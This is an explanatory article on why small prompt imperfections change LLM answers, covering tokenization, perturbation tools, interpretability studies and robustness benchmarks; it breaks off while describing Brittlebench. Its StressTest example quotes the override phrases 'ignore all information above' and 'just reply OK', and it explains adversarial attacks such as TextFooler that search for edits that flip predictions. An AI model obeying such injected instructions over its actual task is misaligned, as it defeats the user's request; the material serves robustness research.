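# Why small imperfections in prompts change the answers of large language models, and how training compares with rewriting the prompt

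## How a prompt becomes an answer, and what counts as a small imperfection

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The prompt is the text a person supplies, usually a question or an instruction. Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of such a model to give different answers to prompts that a person would take for the same request. A typo, an odd synonym, a stray sentence or an extra line break can be enough to change the answer. The two main remedies researchers have tried are cleaning up the prompt before the model answers and training the model so that the flaw no longer affects the answer. Judging either remedy requires some understanding of how a model turns a prompt into an answer and which flaws count as small.

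### From prompt to answer

First, a program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary and are often parts of words. A common word such as "decide" may well be a single token, but the misspelling "decmde" is almost certainly not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces.

The model then computes scores. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, write this step as a function g with parameters θ. For an input S of T tokens and a vocabulary V, the output g_θ(S) is a table with T rows and |V| columns. Each row holds one score, a logit, for every token that could come next at that point in the text. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns a row of them into probabilities:

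p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that only two tokens are serious candidates, with logits of 2.0 and 1.5. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 62% and 38%. If something in the prompt raises the lower logit by 0.6, the probabilities become roughly 48% and 52%, and the second token is now more likely than the first.

Decoding is the rule that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and a changed answer may be due to sampling rather than a typo. With either method, the model adds the chosen token to the end of the text, computes a new row of logits, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

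### Instruction and data

Many prompts combine an instruction, which specifies the task, with the material to perform it on. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, write this input as [P, x], where P is the instruction and x is the material. They call P the "prompt", but "instruction" is less confusing because people also call the whole input a prompt.

The appendix of Yang and colleagues' paper includes an example of the division between instruction and data. The instruction begins "Examine the sentence and decide if its grammar is 'Acceptable' or 'Unacceptable'", and its second sentence restricts the reply to one of those two words. The data is the sentence to be judged. The instruction serves as a template because it stays fixed while the data changes.

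A typo in the data appears in one test item, while a typo in the template appears in all of them. When the task is to judge grammar, a misspelt instruction doesn't change the right answer, but a misspelling in the sentence being judged may make an acceptable sentence unacceptable, in which case the model should change its answer. Some requests, such as Zhu and colleagues' example "Write a story about a fox", have no separate data, so noise can only occur in the instruction.

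Noise in the instruction and noise in the data can also add up. On five language tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4 averaged 81% accuracy with clean instructions and clean data, and 67% when the data came from a collection of deliberately altered examples. Altering the instruction as well lowered the average to between 11% and 65%, depending on how it was altered.

Studies differ in where they put the noise. Zhu and colleagues mainly alter instructions, while *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) alters the questions of existing benchmarks. Yang and colleagues' benchmark has noise in the instruction templates, but their training examples can also have noise in the data. In one example, the task is to decide whether two questions are the same, and one of them reads "How can I make my and 1+1=2 hair grow?"

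### Four kinds of imperfection

Small imperfections fall into four kinds, according to what they touch:

- Character-level noise is misspelling: letters missing, added, swapped or wrong.
- Word-level noise replaces a word with another of supposedly similar meaning.
- Sentence-level noise adds material that has nothing to do with the request.
- Formatting noise leaves the words alone and changes the spaces, separators, quotation marks or line breaks around them.

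Published classifications group these imperfections slightly differently. Romanou and colleagues, for instance, count runs of extra spaces inside the text as word manipulation, and use "padding" for characters placed around the prompt, by default five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end. Five blank lines above the grammar instruction would be padding.

For the other three kinds, most studies of prompt noise use procedures that predate chatbots. Yang and colleagues use four of these procedures and show how each changes the grammar instruction.

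| Procedure | Kind of noise | Changes to the grammar instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | character | "decide" becomes "decmde", "reply" becomes "repvly", "must" becomes "umst"; the second "Acceptable" becomes "Acceptabe" |
| TextFooler | word | "its grammar" becomes "ses typist"; "Your reply must" becomes "Aimes reply didn"; the second "or" becomes "be" |
| CheckList | sentence | "g0vBZf3tQC" appears between the two labels, "X9K2mN8pQr" at the end |
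| StressTest | sentence | "and ignore all information above" follows "Examine"; "and just reply OK" comes at the end |

The grammar task is an illustration only. It is not among the five datasets on which Yang and colleagues measured accuracy.

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, a method that first ranks the words of a text by how much the classifier's output depends on them. One of its scores is the output for the full text minus the output when an "unknown" marker replaces the word. Others compare the output with and without the word as the text is read from the front or from the back. DeepWordBug then misspells the top-ranked words by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting letters, so that "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". Changing one letter could have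 a large effect because the classifiers of the time looked words up in a dictionary and treated a misspelt word as "unknown" when it wasn't there.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built TextFooler (some of Yang and colleagues' tables call it "TextFolder"). It also starts by ranking words, here by deleting each in turn and recording how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. It skips function words such as "the" and "when". For each remaining word, in order of importance, it then proceeds as follows:

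1. It collects up to 50 candidate synonyms, meaning words whose vectors lie close to the original's (a cosine similarity above 0.7) in a set of word vectors made for finding synonyms.
2. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech.
3. It puts each candidate into the sentence and discards those that change the sentence's overall vector too much.
4. If any survivor changes the classifier's prediction, it takes the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it takes the survivor that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

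Words with similar vectors do not always have similar meanings. Gao and colleagues had already warned of this when discussing an earlier attack, and *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020), which describes a rival to TextFooler, notes that some of its own candidates are not synonyms. "Ses typist" seems to be an example, since "ses" is a French possessive that is close to "its" in some sense but useless in an English instruction. The example also breaks TextFooler's original rules, because the procedure should skip function words such as "its" and "or", and replacing "or" with "be" changes the part of speech. A looser version of the published method probably produced this prompt.

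*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) modelled CheckList on software testing, as a grid that crosses linguistic abilities with types of test, not as a noise generator. One type is the invariance test, which, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises it, makes a change that preserves the correct label and expects the prediction to stay the same. Studies of prompt noise apply this idea narrowly. They describe generating 50 random strings of ten letters and digits and appending them to the prompt, although in the grammar example one string appears in the middle. Results "under CheckList" in these studies are therefore results about random strings.

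StressTest has the most careful justification of the four, at least in its original setting. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) studied the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. They added phrases such as "and true is true". Joining a tautology to a statement with "and" leaves the statement logically equivalent, so the relation between premise and hypothesis cannot change. Human annotators' labels matched the original ones in 91% of cases with one added tautology and in 85% when the phrase appeared five times.

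That argument applies only to statements. An instruction such as "Decide if the grammar is acceptable and true is true" has no truth value to preserve. A human reader would still see the addition as harmless nonsense, but logic no longer guarantees that it is harmless. Without that proof, it is easy to include additions that were never tautologies, such as "and just reply OK".

### When a perturbation preserves the meaning

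A perturbation turns a clean prompt into a noisy one, and it tests the model fairly only if the request stays the same. Jin and colleagues required that people still give the same answer, that the text keep its meaning, and that it read naturally. Typos fail the last condition by design, so that condition is too strict for noise. Romanou and colleagues use a more suitable criterion, tied to the task. Under it, a perturbation is meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes no information needed to reach it. Two texts can be equivalent in this sense and still be split into very different sequences of tokens.

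By this criterion, "decmde", "repvly" and "umst" all pass easily, because any reader of English can recover the words and the task doesn't depend on them. The random strings also pass, though the one between the two labels might make a reader hesitate briefly.

"Acceptabe" is harder to classify. It is also a one-letter slip, but it falls inside a label that the model has to reproduce. Taken literally, the noisy instruction requires the answer "Acceptabe" or "Unacceptable", and an exact-match grader would reject "Acceptabe". The correct spelling remains in the first sentence of the instruction, so a sensible reader can work out what was meant, and the typo arguably still counts as a small imperfection. But unlike a typo in "decide", it changes the requested output.

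The TextFooler version arguably fails because "Decide if ses typist is 'Acceptable'" no longer specifies what to judge. A person could guess from the labels that the task involves some kind of acceptability, but the necessary word, "grammar", is missing. A wrong answer would therefore be at least partly due to the prompt.

The StressTest version fails for a different reason, which is that it contains new instructions. The sentence to be judged comes after the template, so "ignore all information above the sentence" can be read as an order to disregard the template. "Just reply OK" contradicts the instruction to answer with one of two labels. A model that answers "OK" has followed the last instruction it received, so it seems wrong to score that answer as a failure to cope with irrelevant text.

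One measure of how common such cases are comes from Zhu and colleagues, who showed five evaluators 100 pairs of original and altered instructions. On average, the evaluators found at least 85% acceptable. One rejected prompt had "pause between" two labels instead of "choose between". The evaluators accepted "grammXatically" and, more surprisingly, "Resolve the following mathematical answer" in place of "question". Zhu and colleagues left sentence-level additions out of this check on the grounds that such additions leave the original words intact. But the grammar example shows that an appended phrase can still change the request.

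The prompts that evaluators rejected account for part of the measured loss in accuracy. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must say whether the two mean the same, TextFooler reduced models' accuracy by an average of 37% relative to clean prompts. Without the rejected prompts, the loss was 27%, which is still large, so bad synonyms cannot explain all of it. Romanou and colleagues' more restrained perturbations pass the researchers' own check in nearly every case. The few failures include splitting the phrase "greater than" and deleting a small word such as "of" that relates two quantities.

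### Ambiguity, paraphrase and attack

An ambiguous prompt has more than one reasonable reading, even without added noise. "Is this sentence all right?" might concern grammar, tone or truth. Such a prompt has no single correct answer, so the criterion above does not apply to it. When Naik and colleagues sorted a model's errors by cause, they found that in 6% of the errors they sampled, the right answer was unclear even to people. They built no test for this category because they thought it unreasonable to expect models to handle it.

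Paraphrase replaces one well-formed wording with another that means the same thing, such as "Compute the result of" with "calculate the answer to the following problem". Models can be sensitive to paraphrase too, but Romanou and colleagues treat it as a separate class. This makes sense because a spelling checker could in principle undo a typo, while a paraphrase contains no mistake to correct.

Imperfections are harder to distinguish from attacks, because some of the test tools were built as attacks. DeepWordBug and TextFooler query the model to find the words that matter most to its prediction and alter those, whereas people don't choose their typos for maximum effect. TextFooler continues until the prediction changes or it runs out of words. On one set of movie reviews, it reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model of the time, from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing about a sixth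 of the words.

Zhu and colleagues say they aim to simulate errors that ordinary users make, yet their procedure searches for the change to an instruction that does the most harm across a whole dataset. Finding one such change takes about 100 passes through the data on average. Yang and colleagues describe a more random method, which applies a character- or word-level perturbation four to eight times, or a sentence-level one once or twice. Four to eight perturbations is still a lot for an instruction of twenty words. But results from searched perturbations are closer to the worst case, so results from random ones are a better guide to what a careless typist can expect.

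## Why a small change in the prompt can change the answer

A typo makes the tokenizer split a word into unfamiliar pieces, from which the first layers of the model partly rebuild the word. Because the repair is incomplete, the model's internal representation differs slightly from the one the clean prompt produces, and this difference shifts the logits. The answer changes only if the shift is larger than the gap between the two leading candidates, so many typos have no visible effect.

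### How a typo splits a word

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a typo splitting a word. "Young" is a single token, but a stray "e" turns it into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". "You" is a common token whose meaning has nothing to do with age.

One wrong letter usually changes more than one token. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared token sequences before and after an edit. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. When they replaced 10% of the characters, the token sequence changed 6 to 10 times as much as when they deleted 10% of the words. That ratio exaggerates the effect of a single typo, because replacing a tenth of all characters damages about four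 in ten five-letter words, while deleting a tenth of all words affects only one in ten.

The damage from a misspelling also depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect models, found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to one-letter errors. Tokenizers that use smaller pieces split a misspelt word more like the correct one.

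### How the early layers rebuild the word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and revises these states in a series of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's state, and a feed-forward network then transforms each state separately.

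Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how these layers put a split word back together in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took correctly spelt words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B, an open 32-layer model from Meta. They ran each word whole and in two pieces, then compared the hidden states near the end of the model. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions for the next token were almost the same as for the whole word. When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

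Across all 8,933 words, the most probable next token was the same as for the intact word in 78% of the best-rebuilt fifth of splits, compared with 24% of the worst-rebuilt fifth.

Busigin and Pinter copied parts of the computation from a successful run into a failed one to find out where the rebuilding happens. The model rebuilds "poor" well from the pieces "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". The last piece is the same in both, so the difference must come from the first. Copying the attention output of the second layer moved the failed run 53% of the way towards the successful one. In pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od", copying the attention output had almost no effect, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore carries a signal from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward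 network combines that signal with the last piece. Attention and the feed-forward network had the same roles in all twelve models. The process took between one and ten layers, depending on how the model encodes token positions.

Models often rebuild words from their tokens incompletely. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) also found that this rebuilding happens mainly in the early to middle layers, but 23% of multi-token words could never be decoded from the hidden state of their last token.

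In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split prompts into single characters before giving them to models. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, Google's Gemma-2-9B lost 4 to 8 percentage points of accuracy and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B lost 2 to 9, but Meta's smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost 31 to 36. The researchers could find many of the original words in the models' hidden states. When they removed those words from the early layers onwards, accuracy fell substantially, so the models depend on the rebuilt words.

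However, the share of words a model recovers is a poor guide to its accuracy. At its best layer, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56% to 71% of the words, more than Qwen2.5-7B's 51% to 55%, but it still lost far more accuracy. Late recovery may be part of the reason, since Llama's early layers recovered only about a quarter of the words.

### Neurons and attention heads that respond to typos

In these splitting experiments, every letter is correct. A typo introduces a wrong letter as well as a split, and Tsuji and colleagues tried to separate the two problems. They asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan", and misspelt the most important words in the definition. As a control, they split the correctly spelt word into as many tokens as the typo produced. For example, the typo "youneg" became "you" and "neg", so the control split "young" into "y" and "oung".

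They then looked for neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, that were more active for the typo than for both correctly spelt versions. If s_n is the average activity of neuron n on one version of the data, its score is:

Δ_n = s_n(typo) − max(s_n(clean), s_n(split))

The top 0.5% of neurons by this score count as "typo neurons". Many of them are in the early layers in Gemma 2, and in the late layers in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. All three families also have many in the middle layers, where models draw on the wider context. So models probably don't repair typos only in the early layers, which makes sense because a person also uses the rest of the sentence to work out what "youneg" means.

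Switching these neurons off in the smallest Gemma 2 model (2 billion parameters) lowered accuracy on definitions with one typo from 86% to 73%. Switching off randomly chosen neurons had no such effect. But switching off the typo neurons also lowered accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%, a slightly larger loss. In the 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 3 points on definitions with a typo and 7 points on clean ones. These neurons seem to do general language processing that typos make more demanding, rather than specifically repairing typos. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a neuron that fixes a typo from one whose activity the typo has disturbed.

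The evidence on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, is weaker still. Some heads spread their attention more widely over the context when a typo is present. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, removing those heads lowered accuracy on prompts with a typo from 95% to 67%, but removing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered it to 33%. In that model, the heads that respond most to typos therefore matter less than randomly chosen ones.

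### The margin between the top two answers

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token into logits. When only two tokens are serious candidates, with logits ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the softmax formula reduces to:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)))

Only the difference between the logits matters. A typo that raises both by the same amount changes nothing, while one that reduces their difference moves probability from the leader to the runner-up. The effect of the same shift on a close decision and a clear one looks like this (the numbers are invented):

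| Logits | Margin | Probabilities | Margin after a shift of 0.3 | Probabilities after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 and 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| 5.0 and 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 3.7 | 0.98 and 0.02 |

With greedy decoding, the shift changes the first answer but not the second, which would change only if the shift were more than thirteen times as large. Sampling has no such threshold, so the shift just raises the runner-up's probability in the first case from 45% to 52%.

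The same typo can thus change the answer to one question but not another. It can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, if the right answer was a close second. Even if none of a model's answers change, some may have been close to changing, which a count of correct answers does not measure.

### An upper bound on the change

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, asked how far the output can move for a given shift in the hidden state. Let h₀ be the hidden state that one prompt produces at some layer, h₁ the state that an equivalent prompt produces, and Δh the difference between them. Let π(y | h) be the probability of the next token y. If the shift is small, the logarithm of this probability changes almost in a straight line (a first-order Taylor expansion):

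log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh

The gradient, ∇log π, lists how fast the log-probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖

For example, if the gradient has length 0.1 and the shift has length 3, the log-probability can change by at most 0.3. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so if the bounds for the two leading tokens add up to less than the margin, the answer cannot change.

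This holds only as far as the straight-line approximation is accurate, which it may not be for large shifts. A high bound also doesn't mean the output will change much, since the hidden state can move in a direction that hardly affects the answer.

Liu and Chu measured the bound in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, none with more than 4 billion parameters, and found that it tended to rise from layer to layer in all of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the gradient shrank, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70. They contrast this with an image classifier whose layers mostly pull pictures of the same class together, and conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart.

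The two measurements are not comparable. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu first scaled every vector to length 1, which caps the distance at 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling, so part of the growth in the language models may come from longer vectors.

For more direct evidence, they ran two equivalent prompts, replaced the hidden state of one with that of the other at a chosen layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual. In Qwen1.5-4B, on a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer originally differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73. This confirms that the hidden state carries the sensitivity, although giving two runs the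 same state would be expected to bring their outputs closer.

Liu and Chu also compared seven types of modification by how far each moves the hidden state.

| Type | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Word in the first half | "helpful" becomes "useful" in "You are a very helpful AI assistant" |
| Word in the latter half | "correct answer" becomes "suitable answer" |
| Slight misalignment | "correct" disappears and "below" appears a few words later |
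| Strong misalignment | the closing instruction moves to the front |
| Typos | keyboard slips in up to three words |
| Orthographic errors | extra or missing spaces, a letter in the wrong case, stray punctuation |
| Paraphrase | GPT-5.4 replaces one to three words with equivalents |

In most cases typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by orthographic errors and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to typos disrupting the tokens most and paraphrases leaving most of them intact. Strong misalignment always had a larger effect than slight misalignment. Some models were affected more by changes in the first half of the template, others by changes in the second half. The paper's main text ranks misalignment above word replacement, but its appendix reports the opposite for every model and dataset.

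These rankings are all based on distances between hidden states, not on changed answers, but the two seem to be related. Within each family, models with a higher average bound tended to switch more often between right and wrong answers when the template changed, though each family had only two or three models.

### Changing the split without changing the text

A typo changes both the spelling and the tokens. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found a way to change only the tokens. The word "probable" is normally one token, but if the vocabulary also contains "prob" and "able", the same word can be encoded as two. Switching to such an alternative encoding is called retokenization. Because the text stays the same, any change in the output must come from how the text is split into tokens.

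Most of the experiments used OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In one, the researchers showed the model a passage split into tokens in an unusual way, followed by the same passage split normally. The model's average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability of each token) fell from about 2.5 to 0.06 on the second copy. That copy would have been as hard to predict as new text if the model had understood nothing of the first, so the model recovered nearly all of the content. This ability developed gradually during training.

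Splitting the same prompt into tokens differently can be enough to change a model's answer. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, different splits led to different programs, even with greedy decoding. Many problems were solved less reliably, while a few were solved only when the prompt was retokenized. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the answers to many questions were almost always right or almost always wrong however the prompt was split, as one would expect if the questions' margins were wide.

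Jain and colleagues also tested the model on HumanEval prompts with typos, and it solved more problems than with retokenized prompts. They take the gap as a sign that typos act largely through the changed text and not only through how it is split into tokens. But the comparison can't show how much of a typo's effect comes from splitting, because the two disturbances weren't equally severe. The typos affected only the problem descriptions, while retokenization could also affect the surrounding code, and the retokenized prompts had more tokens than the prompts with typos.

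### How one early change carries through a long answer

With greedy decoding, two runs produce identical text until the most likely next token differs between them. After that, their inputs differ by more than the typo, because each run's output becomes part of its input.

Suppose a word problem says that a shop has 12 boxes of 6 pens and 9 pens break, and asks how many unbroken pens are left. If the model starts with "12 × 6 = 72", it is likely to reach the correct answer, 63. If a typo in the prompt makes it start with "12 − 9 = 3 boxes" instead, the later steps build on that line and lead to 18, even though the arithmetic in every step may be correct.

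Longer answers also have more places where a change can occur. If each of 1,000 tokens had an independent 0.1% chance of flipping to a different token, the chance of at least one flip would be about 63%. Independence is a crude assumption, and most flips would be harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore". A model may also correct a mistake later in the answer.

Jain and colleagues compared the structure of the HumanEval programs and found that the correct ones varied widely, so a run can diverge and still reach a right answer. They compared finished programs, however, and did not trace a mistake from one reasoning step to the next.

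### Models that work on bytes

If splitting words into pieces is a large part of the problem, models that avoid it should tolerate typos better. Byte-level models process text as bytes, the units in which computers store it, instead of using a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. An English letter is one byte, so replacing a letter with another changes only that byte.

*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) tested a byte-based model on a noisy version of HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible continuation of a text. The byte-based model scored on average 8 points higher than a token-based model trained on the same data.

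*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports a more mixed result for models with 7 billion parameters on HumanEval. On clean prompts, the token-based model solved 32.9% of the problems and the byte-level model 26.2%. On perturbed prompts, the token-based model solved 14.9% and the byte-level model 18.7%. The byte-level model thus kept about 71% of its clean score, while the token-based model kept about 45%. A third model, trained mostly on compressed text, matched the token-based model on clean prompts and solved 19.1% of the problems on perturbed ones, so the byte-level model's lower score on clean prompts may be avoidable.

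Tao and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison using encoders, models that turn a sentence into a vector and do not generate text. They gave a character-level encoder and three token-based ones the same further training. With 10% of characters corrupted, the character-level encoder kept 70% of its performance on clean text in a sentence-similarity test, while the others kept 49% to 55%. When the researchers deleted words instead, all four kept 85% to 90%, so the character-level encoder had an advantage only when the corruption affected how words were split into tokens.

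### Splitting, rarity or attachment to templates

Two other explanations compete with token splitting. Misspelt words may cause trouble simply because they are rare in training data, or a model may have learned to depend on particular templates.

There is strong evidence that typos affect models by changing how the tokenizer splits words. Besides the retokenization and character-level results, Tao and colleagues found that models with the same tokenizer respond more alike. Across nine sentence encoders, the response to character noise varied by 14.2%, but within two groups that shared a tokenizer it varied by only 5.6% and 8.6%. Models that share a tokenizer often share a design or training data too, which may explain some of the similarity.

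How words split into tokens explains only part of the effect. When a word edit and a character edit changed the same number of tokens, the word edit moved the model's representation about three times as far, presumably because it removed or altered meaning. Much of the harm from poor synonyms and stray sentences must therefore have another cause.

The effect of rarity is harder to separate from the effect of splitting. Retokenization can change the answer while keeping a common spelling, so an unusual spelling isn't necessary. But it also produces a token sequence that hardly ever appears in training data, so the rarity of the sequence could still be the cause.

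Further training on noisy text gives indirect support to this idea. In Tao and colleagues' experiments on generative models, it reduced the distance between the output probabilities for clean and noisy text from 0.30 to 0.17, where the maximum is about 0.69, without changing the tokenizer. But OLMo-2 got better at handling unusual splits without any deliberate training on them, so familiarity with the exact sequence cannot be essential. None of these experiments compared common misspellings such as "definately" with rare ones that split into the same number of tokens, which would be a cleaner test.

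The evidence that models learn to favor particular templates is weaker. Liu and Chu found that the template accounted for more of the variation in the logits than the question did in every model except the two smaller GPT-2 models. But some of their twelve templates end with "Answer:", after which a letter should come next, while others stop after the last option, where a letter is only one of many reasonable continuations. The logits would differ between such templates even in a model that had not learned to favor any of them.

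Formatting changes offer a better test, because a model that did worse on unfamiliar layouts should do so whether it works on tokens or bytes. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, changes to whitespace and indentation sharply reduced the token-based model's score but barely affected the byte-level model's. At least for code, then, the way text is split into tokens seems to account for much of the sensitivity to formatting as well.

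## How sensitivity is measured, and what tests of current models find

A small change to a prompt can correct some answers and spoil others, so a model's total score may hardly move even though many of its answers change. Researchers measure prompt sensitivity in four main ways, and whether a model looks stable or fragile can depend on which one they use.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop. If A_clean is the share of questions a model answers correctly with clean prompts, and A_noisy the share with noisy ones, then:

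accuracy drop = A_clean − A_noisy

The performance drop rate (PDR), which Zhu and colleagues introduced to compare tasks with different scoring systems, expresses the loss as a share of the clean score:

PDR = 1 − A_noisy / A_clean

A PDR of 0.2 means that the model lost a fifth of its score. A negative PDR means that the noise helped.

The two measures can rank models differently. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, the most harmful word-level perturbation lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for OpenAI's GPT-5 (9.32 percentage points) and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B (9.42 points). But GPT-5 started from 74.0% and Llama from 43.5%, so their PDRs are 13% and 22%.

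Some comparisons have no natural clean version, for example when several layouts of a prompt are equally correct. In that case researchers can report the best-to-worst gap, where A_j is the accuracy with version j:

gap = max_j A_j − min_j A_j

The gap can only grow as researchers try more versions, so a gap over ten versions isn't comparable with a gap over a hundred.

All three measures compare total scores and miss changes that cancel out. Romanou and colleagues' variance split looks at each question separately. Let Y be 1 when the model answers a question correctly and 0 when it doesn't, let D stand for the question, and let P stand for the version of the prompt. The variance of Y then has two parts:

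Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

E_P[Y | D] is the share of versions under which the model gets question D right. The first part, V_item, is large when the model gets some questions right under nearly every version and others under almost none. The second part, V_prompt, is large when the same question comes out right under some versions and wrong under others. The brittleness score is the prompt's share of the total:

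Π = V_prompt / (V_item + V_prompt)

A small invented example shows what this adds. Four questions each appear in four versions, and 1 marks a correct answer.

| Question | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Share correct | Variance across versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
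| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

Every version scores 50%, so the accuracy drop, the PDR and the gap are all zero. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last column averages 0.125, so half the variance comes from the prompt. Whether the model answers question C or D correctly depends on the wording.

A model can have a high brittleness score even when few of its answers change. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 questions right under every version of the prompt and the other two right half the time. The total variance is 0.0099 and V_prompt is 0.005, which gives a score of 51%. A weaker model that is always right on 40 questions, always wrong on 40 and right half the time on the other 20 has ten times as many unstable answers, but it scores 20%.

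Sampling can also change an answer, even when the prompt stays the same. Measuring this effect requires several runs per prompt and adds a third part to the formula, E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)], the average variance between runs R of the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their results count sampling noise as prompt sensitivity, and they call their V_prompt an upper bound for this reason. The bound is probably fairly tight for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero, a setting close to greedy decoding. They mention no such setting for GPT-5.

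### Early benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues' 2023 benchmark PromptRobust, also published as PromptBench, tested seven kinds of attack on the instructions for 13 datasets. Replacing words caused an average performance drop rate (PDR) of 31% to 33%, misspellings 17% to 21%, and appended sentences 11% to 12%. NoisyPromptBench, a later benchmark that accompanies the training method CoIPO, uses four of these attacks to add noise to prompts.

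PDR varied much more between models than between attacks. It averaged 69% for Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, 51% for Llama 2 13B, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is probably too low, because searching for harmful prompts on GPT-4 was too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues reused the ones they had found for ChatGPT. In their tests, prompts made to harm one model usually did much less harm to others. They also probably inflated the losses by attacking only the three best of ten instructions of each type, because an instruction that ranked high partly by luck will tend to score lower after almost any change.

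Sclar and colleagues (2024) studied formatting alone. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), their method, FormatSpread, varies separators, capital letters and spacing, and measures how far apart the scores are. The 2026 paper also cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst rewordings of a prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat, with the worst scoring 9.38%.

These results showed that the problem existed, but they are a poor guide to its current size because the models tested are several generations old and PromptRobust measures something close to the worst case.

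### How Brittlebench works

Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues published in March 2026 and revised in October, covers more recent models and doesn't search for the most harmful change. It includes two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (with its internal reasoning set to minimal), and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The open-weight models are three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three Llama models.

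The main tests use six multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU covers many school and university subjects, ARC school science, GPQA graduate-level science, TruthfulQA common misconceptions, MathQA mathematics and LogiQA logic. The perturbations fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, missing function words, words split or run together, and extra spaces.
- Padding surrounds the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks.
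- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword the question by changing its words, its syntax or both freely.

The word-level settings alter the text heavily. By default, each word has a 50% chance of receiving a typo. The extra-space perturbation has a 10% chance of adding one to ten spaces after each character. If applied exactly as described, it would split about a third of five-letter words.

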